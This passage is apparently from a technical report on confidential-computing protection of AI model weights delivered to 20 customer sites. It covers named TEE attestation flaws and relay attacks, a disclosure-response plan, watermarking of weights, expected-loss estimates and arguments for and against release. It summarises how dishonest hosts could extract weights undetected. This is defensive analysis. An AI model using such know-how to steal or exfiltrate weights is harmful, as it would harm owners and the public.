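In the release sequence described earlier, a machine that receives a diverted message cannot open it without the one-time private key. But if the host has extracted that key through a flaw like Mior, it can open the message on any computer. A service that sends the model key over an attested connection without also encrypting it to a one-time key relies entirely on the link between the connection and the attestation.

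A list of known processors would not help if the attestation came from a listed processor and the connection ended somewhere else.

The owner can change both the key-release service and the software in the virtual machine without waiting for a chipmaker. An Internet Engineering Task Force working group is adding formal verification, a mathematical check of the protocol's security, to its standards work. This check could rule out more relay attacks, but its result would still depend on assumptions about the hardware, including that private keys stay private.

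### What each flaw could expose

The table applies the findings to the 20 sites. The entries about weights and model keys are inferences, because none of the teams reported attacking a machine that was serving a large model.

| Flaw | What could leak | Could a false machine get the model key? | Can the owner recognize a patched machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDX migration flaw | Model key and weights, if the virtual machine allows migration | Not shown | Yes, from the TDX module's version |
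| Fabricked | Model key and weights | Yes | Yes, from the attested version |
| BreakFAST | Model key and weights | Yes | Yes, from the attested version |
| Staleus | Model key and weights | Probably | Only indirectly |
| Mior | Model key and weights | Yes | Yes, if the fix raises an attested version number |
| Skyfall | Model key, and perhaps small parts of the weights | Not shown | Yes, if the fix raises an attested version number |
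| Relayed connection | Model key | Yes | No, because the fault is in the protocol |

Like the physical attacks, these may leave no trace in the owner's release log. The host may have records of crashes, changed firmware or an unfinished migration, but it can delete them.

Attesting again while the model runs might catch a host that turned debugging on and left it on, because attestations include the debug setting. In the TDX attack, however, the host turns on debugging in an imported copy, so the original machine's attestation may look normal throughout.

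### A patched machine's history

Suppose one of the 20 sites uses an EPYC 9135. It installs AMD's November 2025 package and receives the model key on 1 January 2026. When AMD publishes the advisories on Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus that spring, the site already has the fixes and passes every new version check. But the November package does not stop Mior, and AMD's first listed fix for it is dated 12 August. The site is therefore exposed for at least 223 days, even though the owner and the customer follow AMD's published advice throughout.

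When the site installs the Mior fix and attests again, the new attestation is good evidence about its current firmware but almost none about what happened in the previous 223 days. A host that stole the weights in March can install the update as easily as an honest one.

Bayes' rule makes this more precise. Let $T$ mean that the host has already taken the weights, and $A$ that its machine passes attestation after the update. Then

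$$P(T \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid T)\,P(T)}{P(A \mid T)\,P(T) + P(A \mid \text{not } T)\,P(\text{not } T)}.$$

If thieves and honest hosts are equally likely to update, this equals $P(T)$. An owner who thought there was a 5% chance of theft before the update should still think so afterwards.

Passing attestation could even slightly raise the probability that a host has stolen the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that hosts with a stolen copy update on time 95% of the time, to avoid attention, while honest hosts do so 80% of the time because some are short of staff. If the chance of theft was 5% beforehand, it rises to about 5.9% for a site that passes. But a host that is still trying to steal the weights has a reason to delay the update, so a late update isn't reassuring either.

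## Late 2026: What weight owners can do, and whether to release at all

When researchers disclose the next flaw, the owner will have to respond without knowing whether any of the 20 hosts has already exploited it. SGX.Fail urges developers to prepare a recovery plan in advance. For model weights, the plan could have six steps.

### Six steps after a disclosure

1. Stop releases to affected versions. The owner raises the minimum versions in the release policy, or stops all releases if it is still unclear which versions have the flaw. This protects sites that have not received the model key and prevents a flawed site from collecting it again after a restart. It does nothing about weights already in a site's memory, and a host with a stolen attestation key can report whatever version the policy demands.
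2. List every machine that received the key. The release log should give the time, the processor's identity and the version numbers it reported. The list protects nothing by itself, but it shows which customers to call and when each exposure window began. If a host used an attestation key from another machine, the log names that machine instead.
3. End the running workloads. The owner asks each listed host to shut the model down, or refuses to renew its authorization if the software uses expiring ones. An honest machine then clears the weights from memory. This has no effect on copies that a host has already made.
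4. Patch and attest again. This protects the next delivery from the disclosed flaw. It shows almost nothing about what the host did earlier, and it does not help against an interposer, which only different hardware can stop.
5. Replace the model key and the channel keys. The channel keys include the key-release service's TLS keys, the session keys between CPU and GPU, and any keys for encrypted storage. New keys protect later traffic. Anyone who has the old model key can still open a saved copy of the old ciphertext.
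6. Encrypt the next model version under fresh keys. These should be random and unrelated to the old ones, so that a thief who holds an old key cannot use it on the new version. The old model stays as exposed as before.

The order of these steps matters. If the owner shut the sites down before changing the release policy, the sites could restart on flawed firmware and collect the key again. If the owner replaced the model key before the sites patched, it would send the new key to flawed machines.

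NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* makes the key-release authority responsible for auditing releases. An owner who hires another company as that authority needs a contractual right to get the complete release log on the day a flaw is disclosed, because the list in step 2 comes from that log.

The later steps also take longer without preparation. Secret Network took 148 days after its registration freeze to replace its seed, because it first had to build the software to do so.

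Step 6 protects less if the new version is a small update to the old one. Let $W$ be the old weights and $\Delta$ the changes, so that the new weights are

$$W' = W + \Delta.$$

A host that already has $W$ needs only $\Delta$ to get the updated model. If the owner ships $\Delta$ as a separate 1 GB file, a 1 Mbit/s leak could extract it in a little over two hours, compared with 93 days for the full terabyte. So after a suspected theft, a small update is much easier to steal than a new model.

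### Why finding no sign of theft says little

The owner will probably look for signs of theft and find none. How reassuring that is depends on how often a theft would leave a sign the owner could find. Let $d$ be that chance, and suppose the owner thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance of theft. If an honest host never produces a false alarm, the chance of theft after an unsuccessful search is

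$$\frac{0.1\,(1-d)}{0.1\,(1-d) + 0.9}.$$

The chance falls to about 0.6% if the owner would detect 95% of thefts, but only to 9.5% if it would detect 5% of them, which is almost no change from the chance before the search.

For hardware attacks, $d$ is probably low, because the published attacks leave few traces. If a thief uses the model privately, the owner has no other evidence to find.

A thief who publishes the weights is much easier to notice. Meta released its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but it appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent within days (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026, *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*). If nobody has seen a model online, that is good evidence that it hasn't been published, but weak evidence that it hasn't been stolen.

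### Measures that have to come before the release

Before the first key goes out, the owner can still choose who receives the weights and where the machines stand.

| Measure | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Someone trustworthy has to vouch for each machine | Software flaws, and machines that someone moves after the check |
| List of allowed processors | An update whenever a site replaces a processor | Attacks on the listed machines themselves |
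| Machines in a guarded third-party data center | Rent, and the customer cannot run the model in its own building | Software flaws, bribed staff and government orders |
| Separate key for each site and version | One encryption per site, and more keys to manage | Theft of the readable weights |
| Fewer recipients | Lost sales | The same attacks at the remaining sites |
| Different mark in each copy | Preparing the marks, and possibly a slight loss of quality | The theft itself, and any private use of a stolen copy |

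### Proof of Cloud and processor lists

An attestation shows what a machine is running but not where it is. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) uses the term Proof of Cloud for a cryptographic proof that the attesting hardware is in a facility run by an identifiable provider. The aim is to keep the hardware away from people who might fit an interposer. Chuang and colleagues also suggest the stricter measure of sending secrets only to a list of individual processors known to be in secure places.

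Google offers one such check, but only for TDX machines in its own cloud. According to Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*, the verifier takes the processor's identifier from the certificate in the attestation and looks it up in a public registry. The record gives the machine's zone and the date Google last provisioned its attestation certificates. A second check ties the attestation to a particular virtual machine, so a host cannot substitute another machine's attestation. Flashbots, a blockchain infrastructure company, has added Google's check to its verification software to tell a Google data center from "potentially someone's basement".

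The planned Intel system in which operators vouch for their own machines is called Platform Ownership Endorsement and is open to any provider. The verifier compares the machine's identifier in the provider's signed statement with the one in the attestation. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft specification by Intel engineers, defines no way to revoke an individual statement within the format. It recommends short lifetimes, with renewal at each TCB recovery, but Intel's tool issues statements for five years by default. A statement could therefore remain valid for years after someone sells or moves the server.

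A third approach relies on witnesses. Secret Network, Phala, NEAR, Oasis and Nillion all run services on TEEs. After TEE.fail, they launched an alliance, also called Proof of Cloud, whose members check that particular machines are in particular data centers. zkVerify (2025), which joined later, describes a public registry in which several members must sign each entry and nobody can delete one. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, only the first level, with human witnesses, was operating when the essay appeared, and the public could not yet query the registry. Two further levels, with cryptographic checks and continuous monitoring, were still only planned.

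Phala advertises that users can immediately detect and revoke hardware that someone has moved. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach more cautiously describe Proof of Cloud as a snapshot. They point out that a dishonest operator could remove an endorsed machine from its facility and keep producing valid proofs until the statement expires or the provider updates its inventory.

A more basic problem at the 20 sites is that the customers own the buildings. A customer's signed statement that a server is in its own machine room would help against a stranger who had extracted a key from another server, but not against the customer. To get the benefit the blockchain networks want, the weight owner would need an independent data center to hold the machines, which would give the customer less of the control it wanted.

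A list of approved processors is still useful. There are only 20 sites, so the owner can record each processor's identity at installation and refuse all others. After the WireTap attack, Secret Network began to require a vote by its members before a new node could join, unless the node ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Oasis also requires approval for the machines that manage its keys, and some of its services require a large deposit of Oasis tokens. These rules still apply if a TEE fails, and contracts and site inspections could protect the weights in the same way.

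### Fewer sites, and a mark in each copy

The Ritual engineer explains that adding operators makes wrong results easier to catch, because one honest operator running the same calculation can expose them, but makes a shared secret less safe, because any one dishonest operator can leak it. Each site added to the 20 is therefore another place where the whole model can leak.

If a copy escapes, a mark in the weights can help the owner trace it to the site it came from. Liu and colleagues designed marks for mixture-of-experts models, in which a part called a router sends each piece of text to a few of many specialized subnetworks. The owner trains small adjustments to the weights. Each one stays inactive until a prompt contains a secret trigger, then makes the router use a particular group of subnetworks.

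Each customer's identity is a code, and each position in the code has its own trigger. In one example the code has eight positions with six possible symbols each. The owner would train $8 \times 6 = 48$ adjustments once, and could combine them into up to

$$6^8 = 1{,}679{,}616$$

different codes without training the model again. In practice the owner would use far fewer, because the codes have to differ enough to identify customers who combine their copies.

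In tests on five models, Liu and colleagues identified the right customer in up to 100% of cases when they could inspect the weights, and in at least 98.8% when they could see only the model's output probabilities. *EmbTracker* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a related method for models that many parties train together. Its marks survived further training, the removal of some weights and storage at lower precision, and typically changed performance by 1 to 2% at most.

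These results don't guarantee that a mark will survive a determined thief. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) lists a published method for erasing such fingerprints. Liu and colleagues assume that the thief lacks the resources to train a new model on the stolen model's answers at large scale, but a company with its own AI servers may have them. Their marks survive when customers average their copies together, but only up to a number of customers that the owner chooses in advance.

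A mark also identifies the copy but not the person who took it, so a customer could blame an employee or an intruder. Still, a customer that knows its copy is traceable has a reason to guard it, and the owner can use the mark to tell which contract to enforce.

### An expected-loss example

To decide whether the income from the 20 sites justifies the risk, the owner could estimate the expected loss. All the inputs here are invented. Let $q$ be the chance per year that a usable flaw exists, $h$ the chance that a given host then uses it to steal the weights, and $n$ the number of sites. If the hosts act independently, the chance of a theft in one year is

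$$p = q\,[1 - (1-h)^n].$$

Let $V$ be what the owner would lose from a theft in the first year, and $r$ the share of that value that remains after each further year. The owner can lose the secret only once, so the expected loss over five years is

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{5} (1-p)^{t-1}\, p\, V\, r^{\,t-1}.$$

Suppose $q$ is 50%, $h$ is 1%, and the weights start out worth $1 billion and lose half their value each year. Then $p$ is about 9.1%, the chance of a theft within five years is 38%, and the expected loss is about $164 million. With these figures, delivering the weights makes commercial sense only if each site brings in at least $8.2 million more profit over five years than selling the same customer access over a network.

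The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Lower value | Expected loss | Higher value | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a usable flaw | 25% | $85 million | 100% | $305 million |
| Chance that a host uses it | 0.1% | $19 million | 10% | $609 million |
| Value in the first year | $0.5 billion | $82 million | $2 billion | $327 million |
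| Value left after each year | 10% | $100 million | 100% | $380 million |
| Number of sites | 5 | $47 million | 40 | $280 million |

The expected loss varies most with the hosts' behavior, $h$, which has the widest range in the table because nobody knows the true figure to within a factor of ten. The chance of a usable flaw matters less. Even if there is one every year, as there would be with interposers, the expected loss does not quite double.

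The expected loss also depends on whether thefts by different hosts are independent. Suppose a working tool becomes available for only one flaw in ten, and each host then has a 10% chance of using it. The average chance per host is still 1%, but the thefts now cluster around the same flaws, so the expected loss falls to about $82 million.

More than half of the $164 million comes from the first year, when the weights are worth most. An owner who kept the model on its own servers for a year before delivering it would halve the expected loss over the following five years.

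So far, the example counts only the owner's loss. Suppose a theft would also cause $10 billion in harm to other people on average, for instance through cyberattacks, and that this harm does not shrink as the model ages. The expected harm is 38% of $10 billion, or $3.8 billion, which is 23 times the commercial loss. For such a model, the assumed harm matters more than anything in the table except the hosts' behavior, and waiting a year does not reduce it. Most of the people harmed would have no say in the owner's decision.

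### The case for releasing

*How Model Owners Can Deploy Closed-Weight Models Without Fearing IP Theft* (Gururaj, 2026) makes the commercial argument on behalf of Fortanix, which sells the product it discusses. It cites a Gartner survey in which 68% of organizations reported that model owners were reluctant to deploy proprietary models in customers' environments for fear of losing intellectual property. It argues that attested hardware gives regulated companies better models and model owners new markets. The article still acknowledges that TEEs are not immune to side channels or to flaws in hardware and firmware.

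Supporters also point to the effort an attack takes. After TEE.fail, Secret Network said an attacker would have to solder wires and connect special equipment to a machine, which it called "effectively impossible in a data center". This argument, like the chipmakers' exclusion of physical attacks, is reasonable for a guarded cloud but not for a customer's own machine room. It also does not apply to software attacks like Mior.

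Governments are another exception. The Ritual engineer notes that in 2023 the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell its customers. The engineer also suspects that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of the chips they ship and that a government could force them to hand over those keys, but calls this speculative.

Contracts also deter leaks. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach think that simple ownership checks may be enough where the parties have legally enforceable commercial agreements. A lawsuit over a stolen model could cost one of the 20 customers far more than the license. However, a contract binds the company and may not stop one of its employees, and the owner can enforce it only after identifying who leaked the weights.

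The leak of a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024 illustrates both points. VentureBeat reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer. The leaked copy carried a watermark, but neither that nor the customer relationship prevented the leak. The case also gives some support to confidential computing, because Mensch said Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", and encrypted weights in a TEE would probably have stopped an employee from simply copying a file.

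Mensch also called it an old model. This is the depreciation argument, that by the time someone steals the weights, the owner may have something better to sell. The expected-loss example shows that the argument has some force, but an old model can still be close to the best available. The Decoder reported that the leaked model matched or beat Mistral's best open model in most tests, and that in one test, only GPT-4 did better.

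### The case against

The depreciation argument concerns the owner's income. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gives public safety as a separate reason for secrecy. Someone who has the weights can use the model without the owner's restrictions or monitoring, and the report describes at least one leading model as already "irreversibly leaked". A model that can help someone carry out a cyberattack keeps that ability after its owner starts selling a better one.

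In the same report, however, RAND says that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is publicly available. By the same reasoning, a stolen model adds little danger if anyone can download an equally capable one, so an owner can reasonably worry less about an old model that openly published ones have overtaken. But this depends on what other developers have released. The owner has to check whether those models match the old one on the specific dangerous abilities, because its age and price are poor guides.

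The other main objection is that protection against an irreversible loss should not depend on one company's hardware. RAND defines five security levels. For level 4, which should resist most operations by leading state-backed groups, it recommends confidential computing together with guards, isolated storage and hardware limits on how fast data can leave. It also recommends four independent layers of security at level 4 and eight at level 5, with strict limits at level 5 on who supplies the hardware.

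The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing would be a major improvement, but they thought it was not ready for production in mid-2024. A later RAND guide, *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, lists SGX, TDX and SEV among off-the-shelf solutions. It also repeats a company's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". TEE.fail and DDRop have shown that this claim is wrong for current servers.

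A thief who defeats the TEE in the owner's data center still has to get past the guards and the limits on outgoing data, but at a customer's site, the customer controls both. Using chips from two companies does not solve this, because a host that forges the CPU's attestation can present another GPU's attestation as its own.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for level 5, goes further than RAND. It would keep each set of machines with direct access to the weights inside a single facility and limit how fast data can leave it. Links between facilities would need two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one is not enough to expose the data. According to the draft, current commercial AI chips fall short, partly because NVIDIA's Blackwell relies on the CPU's TEE and vendors exclude physical attacks.

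That design rules out delivering weights to 20 customers. But Thiergart and colleagues meant it mainly to protect laboratories close to automating AI research against attackers with budgets of up to $1 billion. It would be excessive for a speech-recognition model.

The owner's own security is also imperfect, as supporters of release could point out. *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, estimated that most leading laboratories were between RAND's security levels 2 and 3. A bank's data center may be no easier to break into. But the customers' copies exist in addition to the owner's, so a thief can choose among 21 places. RAND warns that a less secure extra copy can undo otherwise thorough protection. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, similarly argues that when chips and models are sent abroad, the weights are only as safe as the least secure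 chip and data center that holds them.
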